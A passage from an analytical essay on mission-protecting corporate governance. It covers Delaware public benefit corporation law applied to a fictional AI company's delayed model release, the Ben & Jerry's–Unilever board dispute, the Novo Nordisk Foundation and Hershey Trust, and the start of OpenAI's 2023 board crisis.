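**Who may sue.** The owners of the power grids cannot sue, because PBC directors owe no duty to the people their decisions affect. The three outvoted directors cannot sue as directors, but they can as stockholders if they own enough shares. Under section 367, plaintiffs can enforce the balancing duty only if they own at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Two percent of this company is worth $10 billion, so the $2 million minimum applies, as it does at any listed company worth more than $100 million. Here, 4,000 shares are enough. If this company were private, only its founders and largest investors could realistically reach 2 percent.

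The plaintiffs must own the shares on the day they file. If they sue on the company's behalf, they must also satisfy the separate rule about owning stock at the time of the decision. They cannot avoid the minimum shareholding by presenting the loss as personal, because the current statute also covers "any other type of action". The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) mentioned only suits on the company's behalf.

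A stockholder with $2 million in shares has lost about $20,000 from the delay, which would hardly pay for the first weeks of a lawsuit. A pension fund that owns 1 percent of the company has lost $50 million, so it is more likely to sue.

The directors had evidence on the danger, the cost and the effect on customers. The plaintiffs may dispute the board's conclusions, but they would struggle to show that its preparation was unreasonable, let alone reckless.

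**Were they disinterested?** None of the four gains financially from the delay. The plaintiffs could argue that the directors serve the trust that chose them, but Cook cited decisions from 2022 and 2026 holding that a director does not lose independence just because an investor designated him. The argument is even weaker when the trust has no money at stake. Under the statute, any shares the directors own in the company would not alone create a conflict.

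**Was the decision waste?** The company gave up $5 billion but got time to make its product safer in return. Even if the extra safety had no commercial value, the benefit to the public should still count. Otherwise, every decision made purely for outsiders would be waste, and the balancing duty would mean very little. No court has yet held that a public benefit counts in this way.

The decision therefore passes the tests, and the suit would probably end as the MPower suit did. The directors would not need the exculpation clause. If they had failed one of the tests but had no conflict of interest, the clause would normally protect them from damages, because section 365(c) does not count a failure to balance as disloyalty or bad faith.

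The plaintiffs would then have to seek a court order, and they might not get one in time. Cook refused to speed up the MPower case and dismissed it almost a year after the stockholders filed it. On that timetable, the fictional company would have released its model months before the ruling. So a temporary delay is very hard to challenge in practice, even if the board handled it badly. A permanent ban gives a court more time to intervene.

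### Changing the facts

Suppose the four directors read the safety report but never ask what the delay will cost. The plaintiffs then have a much better argument that the board was not informed, since overlooking a $5 billion loss may well be reckless. But Cook wrote that plaintiffs who call PBC directors' preparation unreasonable must allege that it fell short "as to the three interests". Read literally, this would let a board ignore stockholders' money as long as it had studied the other two.

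That reading can't be right, because directors cannot balance a cost they know nothing about. The passage makes better sense as a response to plaintiffs who thought the committee had searched too briefly for money, rather than forgotten about it. Even if the fictional plaintiffs won this point, the four directors would probably pay no damages. A judge could set the decision aside, and the board could then commission an estimate and vote the same way again.

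The case is more serious if one of the four directors owns $50 million of shares in a rival that stands to gain customers from the delay. That director is not disinterested. A stockholder with a single share could argue that the section 367 minimum does not apply because the claim is an ordinary accusation of disloyalty, not a complaint about balancing. Exculpation does not cover disloyalty, so the director could be personally liable for a very large loss.

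It is less clear whether the safe harbor protects the other three. It refers to each director's own decision, which suggests that it does. But without their colleague's vote the board would have split three to three, so the decision depended on a vote outside the safe harbor. They might also lose the benefit of section 365(c), which applies only "in the absence of a conflict of interest". Cook noticed that this phrase might refer to the directors who made the decision or to the whole board, and in this example there is a conflict on either reading. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that these three had themselves acted disloyally or in bad faith.

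The conflicted director could abstain as a precaution, but the vote would then tie and the proposal to withhold the model would fail. A trust whose appointees hold a board majority of one, like Anthropic's, needs all of them to be free of conflicts when such a decision comes up.

Suppose instead that the four directors have no conflict, and that the safety team and the outside reviewers agree the model is no more dangerous than others already on sale. The directors vote to destroy the model and the research behind it anyway, and can give no reason. This is waste, since neither the company nor the public gets anything in return. Courts tend to treat waste as evidence of bad faith, so exculpation might not protect the directors. They could try to rely on section 365(c), but it would be hard to describe their decision as an honest attempt at balancing that went wrong.

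Few real decisions would be so easy to condemn. If the directors had given up the $5 billion to slightly reduce a remote risk, the decision would still pass, though many people would call them foolish.

### Does the safe harbor also protect neglect of the mission?

The same tests would also protect the directors if they had read the same reports, had no conflict of interest and released the model because they thought $5 billion was worth the danger to the power grid. MPower's own case is not very reassuring on this point, since PBC status helped its directors defeat a complaint about price without anyone having to show that students had benefited.

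In *Unbecoming Public Benefit Corporations*, a review of a book by Michael Dorff, McDonnell (2025) calls the form "cheap talk". McDonnell is a law professor who counts himself among the creators of these statutes. An honest entrepreneur wants to promise investors and employees that they can sue if the company abandons its mission. That promise means little when only stockholders may sue, damages are generally unavailable and the suit will almost certainly fail. The required progress reports do not make up for this, because companies can largely choose what to include and many do little or nothing to comply. McDonnell fears that profit-seeking companies will adopt the form for its reputation and eventually ruin that reputation for everyone else.

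Dorff accepts that enforcement is weak, but would wait until more companies have become PBCs before strengthening it. Meanwhile, he suggests that companies commit to measurable trade-offs, such as a fixed percentage of low-income housing in an apartment building. An AI company could similarly promise not to release a model that failed a named safety test. McDonnell thinks such measures are worth exploring but worries that managers will focus on what is measured and neglect the rest. He would toughen the law now, since stricter duties should mainly deter companies that were never serious about a mission.

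Law professors Fisch and Davidoff Solomon ask what the PBC form is still worth to a company, particularly a publicly traded one, after an amendment to Delaware's statute made it easier for stockholders to abandon the form. Directors who honour the balancing duty have little to rely on if stockholders can vote to abolish it.

McDonnell is right that courts will rarely step in when directors neglect the mission, but stricter review would not necessarily help. As long as only stockholders can sue, most plaintiffs will be people who think the mission cost them too much, and stricter review would give them more chances to win. A charity that had received $2 million of a founder's shares could be an exception if it wanted the company to be more careful. But Anthropic's Trust could not bring such a suit alone, because its single Class T share is far below 2 percent of the company and has no evident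 market value.

McDonnell would prefer to leave the duty much as it is and change who applies it. "We need to change who's in the rooms where decisions happen," he writes. Employees, customers and local communities might elect directors or sit on councils that set policy in particular areas. Some of these groups might also gain the right to sue.

Anthropic's founders treated the PBC form as a first step, as Morley and colleagues put it, and added a trust that chooses directors. In a company with such a trust, the lenient safe harbor mostly helps the mission, because courts leave directors free to give up profit and the trustees can replace directors who never do. If one of the fictional company's four trust-appointed directors had voted to release the model, the trustees could have reacted within days without having to prove a breach of duty.

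This answers the objection only where the trustees care about the mission and understand what the board is doing. The public does not elect the trustees, unlike the representatives McDonnell has in mind, and it cannot sue the directors if the trustees lose interest. Most PBCs have no trust. At MPower, the two investment firms that lent it the money now have the power to appoint seven directors.

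## Ben & Jerry's and Unilever: independent directors who could override an owner

Outside Delaware, directors of the Vermont ice cream company Ben & Jerry's who had no money at stake have already fought its owner, Unilever, over a decision that put a mission ahead of profit. Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and owned every share, but most of the directors chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever on certain questions.

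### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and used it for political campaigns as well as selling ice cream. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, which attracted buyers. Unilever offered $43.60 a share, a deal that Just Food valued at $326 million, and agreed to let an independent board look after the social mission.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, go through the terms clause by clause. Ben & Jerry's became a "close corporation", whose shareholders can restrict the board's powers or abolish the board under Vermont law. The board had only the powers listed in the agreements, and Unilever kept the rest.

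| | Independent board | Unilever |
|---|---|---|
| Main responsibility | The social mission and the integrity of the brand | Finance, operations and everything not given to the board |
| Chief executive | Could block new products, changes to product standards, marketing content and uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought would damage the brand's integrity | Appointed the chief executive after consulting one or two directors |
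| Charity | Divided up the company's donations | Paid for them, for at least ten years |
| Board seats | Nine of 11 | Two of 11, including the chief executive's |

The nine independent directors, called Class I directors, elected one another. Unilever could remove one only if a majority of them asked it to. Two board members could also sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement, according to Food Online (2000). Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, thought the deal's permanence set it apart. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," he said. The directors later used this remark against the company in their court brief, Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

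For the most part, the directors could only block decisions. They did not hire the chief executive or set the budget, and the staff, including the people who ran the website, reported to the chief executive.

The directors' fiduciary duties did little to restrain them. Vermont law required them to act in good faith, with care, and in what they reasonably believed to be the corporation's best interests. It did not require them to put shareholders first, so Unilever could not simply repeat eBay's argument against Craigslist.

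For two decades the two sides kept their quarrels private. The directors say that in 2008 they stopped the company from closing its factory in Waterbury, Vermont. They considered suing Unilever at times but did not do so until 2022.

### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. His territory included the West Bank and other land that Israel has controlled since 1967. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. That October the company narrowed Zinger's licence to "the State of Israel", but he kept selling in the settlements. Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location, so he apparently had little choice.

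On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added, against the board's wishes, that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC News that this was not its position.

Fried and Reiter think the directors exceeded their authority. The agreements tied the directors to the company's "historical social mission", which they say was about things like sustainable farming and philanthropy. The charter also called that mission nonpartisan, and in 2000 the company had promised to help Unilever obtain the rights to do business in Israel. But the mission statement that Fried and Reiter quote in a footnote also aims to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities", and the agreements expressly let the board block uses of the trademark, including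 licences. The directors had a respectable case for ending a licence, but a weaker one for controlling everything the company said about it.

Unilever bore most of the backlash. More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever shares. Zinger sued for breach of contract, and customers brought class actions in Israel. Investors also sued Unilever for allegedly misleading them, but a court later dismissed their case. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor whose fund was buying Unilever shares, advised its chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott.

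In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the West Bank, under the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name but not the English one. Ben & Jerry's board had not consented, and Fortune (2022) reported that it voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees opposed. The transfer had already closed by the time of the vote.

The settlement of that suit in December 2022 let Zinger keep his rights, but Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Under a later amendment, Unilever also agreed to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers or otherwise support them.

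### How the directors lost their seats

The settlement soon led to new disputes. Mittal chose groups that Unilever refused to fund because they supported boycotting Israel, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found Unilever's first refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of withholding payments and blocking statements about Gaza. It later added a claim that Unilever had suppressed criticism of Donald Trump.

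Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, left in 2025. The directors say Unilever forced him out for supporting the company's activism, without properly consulting them. Unilever says he resigned voluntarily. Greenfield quit later that year, during the dispute. Unilever also stopped paying about $5 million a year to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying its trustees had resisted an audit.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping a stake of just under 20 percent. Fried and Reiter suggest that Unilever may have done this partly to escape the directors. It had other reasons too, since the new company also took the Magnum brand, which outsells Ben & Jerry's.

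As the spin-off took place, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws. Soiefer had said that Unilever could not outlast the independent directors by waiting, but the new bylaws set a nine-year term limit that applied retroactively and disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only Magnum's two appointees on the board.

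Magnum accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Her fellow directors had concluded that Unilever's investigation was an act of bad faith. Mittal is suing both companies for defamation.

In August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes his finding that the agreement lists the board's powers "exhaustively" and that they do not include suing on the company's behalf. The Troy Corporation director faced much the same difficulty in Schoon v. Smith. The former directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, and the claims over missed payments survive.

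Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*) that the company had added them improperly, but a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. The new directors have experience in fields such as civil rights and free speech, so they may be more stubborn than Cohen expects. On December 1, Brady (2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns*) reported that the suit was continuing and that the foundation planned to close by the end of the year. Magnum disputes the foundation's account.

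### Fried and Reiter's argument

Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians may do too much as well as too little. Critics usually expect too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares all press for profit and guardians eventually give way. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen. But investors also cannot replace guardians, and nobody can write a pay contract that rewards success at a goal as open-ended as benefiting society. Guardians are therefore "agents without principals", free to make expensive mistakes even by the standards of their own mission.

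Fried and Reiter use the term "double trouble" for cases in which guardians both harm investors and achieve the opposite of their mission. They distinguish this from achieving the mission at investors' expense. If the directors had hurt Unilever but ended sales in the settlements, the arrangement would arguably have worked as intended. Instead, Zinger, whose licence was about to expire, became the permanent owner of the business. Their other example is OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and soon had to take him back. They doubt that either crisis would have happened if investors had appointed the directors.

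Fried and Reiter say this danger can explain why Anthropic let a large majority of stockholders end its Trust. Guardians who know that investors can dismiss them should back down before a dispute escalates. They acknowledge that such guardians are also more likely to do too little.

This is a plausible but incomplete account of what Anthropic's designers were thinking. They had publicly described the override as a failsafe before OpenAI's crisis began, so of the two failures, only Ben & Jerry's could have been a warning to them. Outside investors also no longer clearly control the override, since the founders now hold just over half of Anthropic's general vote.

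Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the Ben & Jerry's disputes. His paper's claims about harm and failure should therefore be checked against the evidence, though his role is no reason to dismiss the paper.

### How much did the dispute cost Unilever?

Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the announcement. The shares fell 8 percent in the first week and more than a fifth within six months. These figures are hard to reconcile, because Unilever was worth about $150 billion beforehand, and a fifth of that is $30 billion.

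A bigger problem is that three days after the Ben & Jerry's announcement, Unilever warned that rising commodity prices would squeeze its profit margins, and its shares fell by as much as 6 percent. On a $150 billion company, 8 percent is $12 billion and 6 percent is $9 billion. If the profit warning caused all of that 6 percent drop, about $3 billion remains for the dispute and everything else that moved the shares that week. The loss due to the dispute could be larger, because some investors who sold after the results may have been partly reacting to the boycott, or it could be close to zero. Comparing Unilever with similar companies over the few days before the results would give a better estimate.

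The six-month figure is even less useful. By January 2022 investors were also reacting to Unilever's failed bid for the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. Ordinary directors, whom investors can replace, had approved that bid. Fried and Reiter list Jope's retirement among the events of the battle over Ben & Jerry's, but the Reuters headline they cite for it mentions the "GSK debacle" and Peltz's arrival, not Ben & Jerry's.

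Gioino puts the divestments at almost $1 billion, less than 1 percent of the company's value, and when a pension fund sells shares, somebody else buys them. Unilever's more certain losses were legal costs, settlement payments, management time and a business it handed over to end a lawsuit. These losses were probably large relative to the $326 million Unilever paid for the subsidiary, but nobody has shown that they came close to $20 billion.

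The arrangement may also have benefited Unilever. The directors claim that Unilever won the bidding because it offered them this structure. Ben & Jerry's sales have grown from $237 million in 1999 to more than $1 billion, and its activism may have contributed to that growth. Whitney Nguyen of NorthStar, an investor in Magnum, said that the social mission "for us as investors, is the brand equity", according to Fortune (2026). On this view, the directors were protecting the value of the owner's brand, even if they did so clumsily.

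That view also has a problem with cause and effect. A commentary in Fortune (2026) blamed the silencing of Ben & Jerry's for a fall of roughly 25 percent in Magnum's shares. Yet Magnum says the brand's sales grew by about 9 percent in the first nine months of 2026, when none of the old independent directors remained. Customers may take years to notice that a brand has changed, or most may buy the ice cream simply because they like it.

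### Did the directors defeat their own mission?

Fried and Reiter are largely right about the licence. The directors wanted sales in the settlements to stop, and their campaign ended with Zinger free to keep selling there for as long as he liked. The directors could reply that Ben & Jerry's itself no longer licenses those sales, that its English name is not on the tubs and that Palestinian farmers were promised money. These points would matter to someone who mainly wanted the company to stay out of the sales itself. Fried and Reiter allow for this when they suggest that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding.

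But the licence was one decision in 25 years. If the directors' account is accurate, they also kept a factory open, resisted cheaper ingredients and got the company to stop using genetically modified ones. Any judgement of the whole experiment, which Fried and Reiter call a spectacular failure, should include those achievements.

The directors could challenge Unilever, but they lost because it controlled the company's operations and used that control to give away what they were trying to withhold. Their defeat is a good argument against dividing authority so vaguely that both sides think they have the last word, but a weaker one against giving guardians clear control of a board.

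### What three cases can show

Fried and Reiter count only three companies in which guardians could override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors could not dismiss the guardians at Ben & Jerry's or OpenAI, and both companies had a crisis. If such arrangements failed at one company in four, two failures out of two would still happen by chance one time in 16, so the record fits a fairly low failure rate as well as a very high one. Ben & Jerry's also went 21 years without an open conflict.

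Their way of choosing cases may make guardians look worse than they are. They leave out Novo Nordisk, which a foundation controls, and Hershey, which a trust controls, because those bodies' missions align closely with investors' interests. But an observer in 2020 might have said the same of Ben & Jerry's, whose politics had helped make it famous. If a company counts as having a built-in conflict partly because the conflict eventually broke out, the sample will tend to exclude the successes.

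The cases prove that double trouble is possible, which critics who worried only about timid guardians tended to overlook. Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians will always cause harm, and their advice that investors should treat such structures as risky is sound. Their stronger claim, that guardians can be "worse than useless", is true of particular decisions but unproven for the arrangement as a whole.

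### Was the board resilient?

van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, a student note in the NYU Journal of Law & Business, reached a kinder verdict. She found that giving independent directors control of the board had been "surprisingly resilient" in preserving the social mission, and far more effective than contractual promises about how the owner would behave. She was no enthusiast for the deal as a whole, since she thought that selling to Unilever had sealed the company's fate.

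Her note appeared months before Magnum changed the bylaws. Until then, the board's record supported her view, since it had outlasted several chief executives and was still fighting its owner after 25 years. But the change weakens her distinction between control and contractual promises, because the directors' control of the board itself depended on a promise. The merger agreement forbade Unilever to remove them, and Magnum argues that making directors ineligible is different from removing them. If the court accepts this, the agreement protected the directors much less than it seemed to. If the directors win, the protection was real but took years of litigation to enforce.

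Fried and Reiter class the directors as fully insulated from investors, but the owner emptied the board in about two months. They reply that the move may be unlawful and that for over four years everyone, including Unilever, behaved as if nobody could remove the directors. That is a fair answer about the harm done in those years, but it suggests that Unilever's caution protected the directors as much as their legal rights did.

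Delaware law also lets bylaws set qualifications for directors, so a similar move against Anthropic's trust-appointed directors is conceivable unless the company's charter or agreements prevent it. At Ben & Jerry's, only the independent Class I directors could elect new ones, so once they had gone, nobody independent was left to choose their successors. But Anthropic's trustees don't need board seats to elect directors, so if a new rule disqualified every director they had elected, they could elect others who met it.

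## Novo Nordisk and Hershey: companies controlled by a foundation or trust

Anthropic's trustees can elect directors but own no economic stake in the company. Foundations and trusts with a mission have controlled other large companies for decades while also owning much of the stock. Two of the best known are the Danish foundation that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the Pennsylvania trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey. Each has been in a public fight over control, and each was pressing for a better financial result.

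### The foundation's hold on Novo Nordisk

Novo Nordisk makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns around 28 percent of its share capital but controls 77 percent of the votes (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2025) because the company has two classes of shares.

Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* lists the foundation's four objectives. The foundation must provide a stable basis for the business and research of Novo Nordisk and the other companies it invests in. It also supports medical research, diabetes research in Danish hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Novo Nordisk's commercial health is therefore part of the foundation's mission, and the company's dividends help pay for the other objectives. Novo Nordisk (2026) set the total dividend for 2025 at 11.70 kroner a share, or roughly 14.6 billion kroner on a 28 percent stake.

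The foundation pursues its humanitarian aims mainly by giving money away rather than by having the company lower its prices. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Novo Nordisk A/S*, a voting record of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, includes a shareholder proposal to cut the price of insulin and other products if Novo's return on equity exceeded 7 percent. Novo's management and the Norwegian fund both opposed it. The proposal could not have passed without the foundation's votes.

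*Corporate M and A 2026*, a guide for lawyers, says that Danish directors owe their duty to the company as a separate legal entity, not directly to its shareholders (Moalem, Bier and colleagues, 2026). They must pursue the company's long-term, sustainable interest, weighing employees, creditors, strategy and financial performance. That seems to give them more room to act against shareholders' interests than an ordinary Delaware board has, but less than a PBC board, since the guide mentions no duty to weigh a public benefit for its own sake. If a controlling shareholder wants something different, the directors must put the company's overall interest ahead of "the preferences of dominant owners".

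Denmark also has a business judgment rule, which comes from case law rather than statute. Jensen, Ross-Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *GPG Corporate M&A 2025 Vol 1*, explain that the Danish Supreme Court hesitates to hold directors liable for well-informed decisions made solely in the company's interest. They add that a director appointed by a majority shareholder may have to withdraw from a decision if that shareholder's interests conflict with the company's. Danish law thus largely matches Laster's position in Trados that whoever appoints a director cannot give that director orders.

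The foundation's board has a different duty. *Recommendations on Professional Foundations Management*, a summary of Danish guidance by the law firm HjulmandKaptain, describes attending to the foundation's interests as that board's only duty. Anyone who sits on both boards must therefore serve both the foundation and the company, and in 2025 the same person became chair of both boards.

### Seven directors leave at once

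Wegovy made Novo the most valuable company in Europe, but its American rival Eli Lilly overtook it in weight-loss drugs. By October 2025 Novo's shares were two-thirds below their 2024 peak. When the company decided to replace its chief executive, the Novo Nordisk Foundation cited the falling share price as a reason to be "closer to the discussions in the company's board". The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who ran Novo from 2000 to 2016, joined the board as an observer. The new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, took over in August 2025 and soon announced 9,000 job cuts.

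On October 21, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that its chair, Helge Lund, its vice chair and five independent directors would step down at a special shareholders' meeting on November 14. Lund said the board had wanted to add some new skills while keeping continuity, but the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". Since the foundation controlled most of the votes, the directors concluded that calling the meeting was in the interest of the company and its shareholders. At the meeting, Lund said the two sides had also failed to agree on "governance principles", which suggests that they disagreed about how closely the foundation should direct the company as well as who should sit on the board.

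In its press release, the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said the board needed new skills and perspectives to support Doustdar's plans, and should not wait for them until the annual meeting in March. Sørensen thanked the old board for governing the company through "years of unprecedented growth". He was much harsher on calls with analysts and journalists that day, as Hipwell and Parker (2025) reported in *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*. He argued that the board had been too slow to recognize how the American market was changing and had let the company expand too far, which he called "a huge failure".

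These reasons were all commercial. Sørensen did not accuse the directors of neglecting patients or medical research. Rajesh Kumar, an analyst at the bank HSBC, told Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen that the foundation was behaving rather like an activist investor.

Many investors shared Sørensen's opinion of the old board but disliked his solution. Novo's shares fell 2.4 percent on the day of the announcement and were down about 5 percent later that week. Mikael Bak, head of the Danish Shareholders' Association, wanted an independent chair within 18 months. Markus Manns, a fund manager whose firm owned Novo shares, thought shareholders might put up with the weaker governance for a while because the company had made such serious mistakes. Norway's wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo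 Nordisk board vote* (2025). Bloomberg's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025) reported that California's teachers' pension fund planned to vote against the changes.

The foundation did not need their support. Shareholders elected Sørensen as chair, along with three other new directors. According to Novo Nordisk's record, he promised to attend to the interests of "all shareholders of the company". Four employee-elected directors and the chief executive of the foundation's investment company kept their seats. Only two of the five shareholder-elected directors now counted as independent. The company said it intended to restore an independent majority among those five seats in March 2026. That month, shareholders re-elected Sørensen and added three directors.

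Novo's results since then have been mixed. By August 2026 its shares had fallen another 15 percent that year and it had cut 15 percent of its workforce, according to Semafor's *Novo Nordisk faces a rough patch* (2026). In November it raised its forecast as it introduced a Wegovy pill in more countries, and its shares rose 4.5 percent, Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026) reported. The finance chief is leaving at the end of the year. He is the eighth member of the executive team to leave or announce a departure since spring 2025, according to Jeppesen and Vestergaard's *Otte udskiftninger på to år* (2026). None of this shows whether replacing the board was a good idea, because Doustdar and his restructuring plan were in place before the new directors arrived.

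The episode shows how quickly a body with enough votes can prevail. Seven directors gave up their seats within 24 days without a contest because everyone knew how the vote would end. Anthropic's trustees have similar leverage over the directors they elect, and might also be able to get those directors to resign just by saying they have lost confidence in them.

### Hershey's trustees look for a buyer

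Milton Hershey, who founded the chocolate company, left most of his fortune to a trust for a boarding school for poor children and orphans. In 2002 the trust held about 77 percent of the company's votes and 31 percent of its stock, nearly the same as at Novo. Hershey stock made up more than half of the trust's assets. Trustees normally have a duty to diversify investments, and a bad decade for chocolate could have damaged the school. In July 2002 it emerged that the trustees wanted to sell the company.

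Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Wrigley, the chewing gum company, offered about $12.5 billion for the company, and Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes together offered about $10.5 billion.

Town residents, factory workers, former pupils and retired Hershey executives campaigned against the sale because they expected a buyer to close plants and move jobs elsewhere. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, sided with them, although his office had earlier encouraged the trustees to diversify. Fisher argued that his power to enforce charitable trusts allowed him to oppose a sale that would harm the community, even if the trust's documents permitted it.

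In September a judge of the local Orphans' Court, which oversees trusts, issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the trustees from committing to a sale while the case continued. An appeals court upheld it in *In re Milton Hershey School Trust* (2002). Neither court made a final ruling on whether a sale would be lawful. The trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject Wrigley's offer and abandoned the plan, and the shares fell back to $65. Pennsylvania then passed a law requiring trustees in this position to consider the effect on the community and notify the attorney general before selling control.

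In 2002, Hershey's trustees tried to sell the company at the best price for the school, and other stockholders also wanted the best price. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, and the town stopped them. The case is therefore not an example of a trust defending a company's character against the market, though people sometimes cite it as one. The trust's documents defined its mission as educating children, and the town's prosperity became a competing purpose largely because Fisher and the courts gave it weight.

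Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated that blocking the sale of Hershey destroyed about $2.7 billion of stockholders' wealth, of which roughly $850 million belonged to the trust. They compared changes in Hershey's share price with the changes expected from movements in the market. News of the sale raised the price by over 25 percent more than expected, and news of the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12 percent.

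These are good estimates of what investors and the school lost that month. They do not show whether Fisher was wrong, because a share price does not reflect the harm that factory closures would have done to the town. But some of the money lost to protect the town belonged to the trust that Hershey had created for poor children.

### Studies of foundation-owned companies

Foundations control many large companies in Denmark, including the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk, so researchers can compare them with companies that have ordinary owners. Economists might expect the foundations to do badly, because their board members cannot keep the profits and no outside investor can replace those members.

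The comparisons mostly contradict that expectation. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose, 2004) compared foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange with other listed companies, and found that the foundation-owned ones did at least as well on accounting returns, stock returns and market value. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer.

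In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen compared foundations with one another, using data on 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They measured "managerial distance", or how far a foundation's structure separates its board from the running of the company, and found that companies with more distance performed better. They suggest that a board at some distance judges the company by its results, much as an outside investor would, whereas a board involved in daily management may start making excuses for it.

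On that view, Sørensen chairing both the foundation and the company is a bad sign for Novo if it lasts long. Bak made a similar argument. A defender of Sørensen could reply that the distance between the foundation and the company had allowed the old board to react too slowly.

These studies cannot show that foundation ownership causes good performance. Founders usually give a foundation a company that has already succeeded, which biases the comparison in favour of foundation-owned companies. These companies may also survive longer partly because nobody can buy them against the foundation's wishes, and a takeover often ends a company's separate existence even when the business is healthy. Distance between a foundation and its company may also result from success, since a growing company is more likely to list its shares and recruit outside directors.

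The studies also measured profits and survival, not whether the foundations had achieved a mission that cost money. So they are decent evidence that people with no financial stake can supervise a company competently, but very weak evidence about what happens when those people deliberately give up profit.

### Who pays when the company gives up profit

Suppose a board gives up $10 billion of the company's value to benefit the public. If a foundation owns 28 percent of the shares, it loses $2.8 billion and the other shareholders lose $7.2 billion. A trust that holds only stock without economic rights, such as Anthropic's Class T stock, loses nothing, so the other shareholders lose the full $10 billion.

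The Novo Nordisk Foundation's stake in the company was worth about $87 billion in June 2025, judging by the value of the Norwegian fund's holding, so a 10 percent fall in the share price would have cost the foundation nearly $9 billion. That gives it a strong reason to notice when the company is doing badly, though it may still misjudge what is good for the company. Investors in Anthropic cannot count on the same protection, so the reassuring results from Denmark should not make them feel much safer.

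A trust with no financial stake in the company is mostly better placed to protect its mission. A foundation that depends on dividends has less to give away if the company holds back a profitable product, so the foundation's directors may convince themselves that the product is safe. Hershey's trustees had a good reason to sell to the highest bidder, because the school would have received the money. Anthropic's Trust would receive nothing from such a sale, so its trustees are freer to consider what a buyer would do with the technology.

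Trustees who lose nothing themselves are more likely to make the mistake of accepting a huge cost to investors for a small gain in safety, and that cost would not show up in the Trust's own budget. A financial stake would make this mistake less likely, but it would also discourage some sacrifices worth making.

This difference supports Fried and Reiter's decision to leave Novo and Hershey out of their count of mission guardians, since the foundation and the trust both fought for outcomes they expected to increase the value of their shares. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so in this respect it is more like the Danish foundations than Anthropic's Trust is.

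## OpenAI, November 2023: a board with a duty to its mission fires the chief executive

Before OpenAI reorganized in 2025, a charity controlled its business, and the charity's directors had even more legal freedom to ignore investors than Anthropic's directors have. On Friday, November 17, 2023, a year after the company released ChatGPT, four of those directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four were leaving the board.

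### A charity in charge of a business

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donations did not cover the cost of the computers it needed, so in 2019 its directors moved the staff and research into a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors. Microsoft started with $1 billion and eventually committed up to $13 billion. According to Fried and Reiter, it owned 49 percent of the subsidiary. The nonprofit, employees and other investors shared the rest. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and elected one another, so investors had no vote on who ran it.

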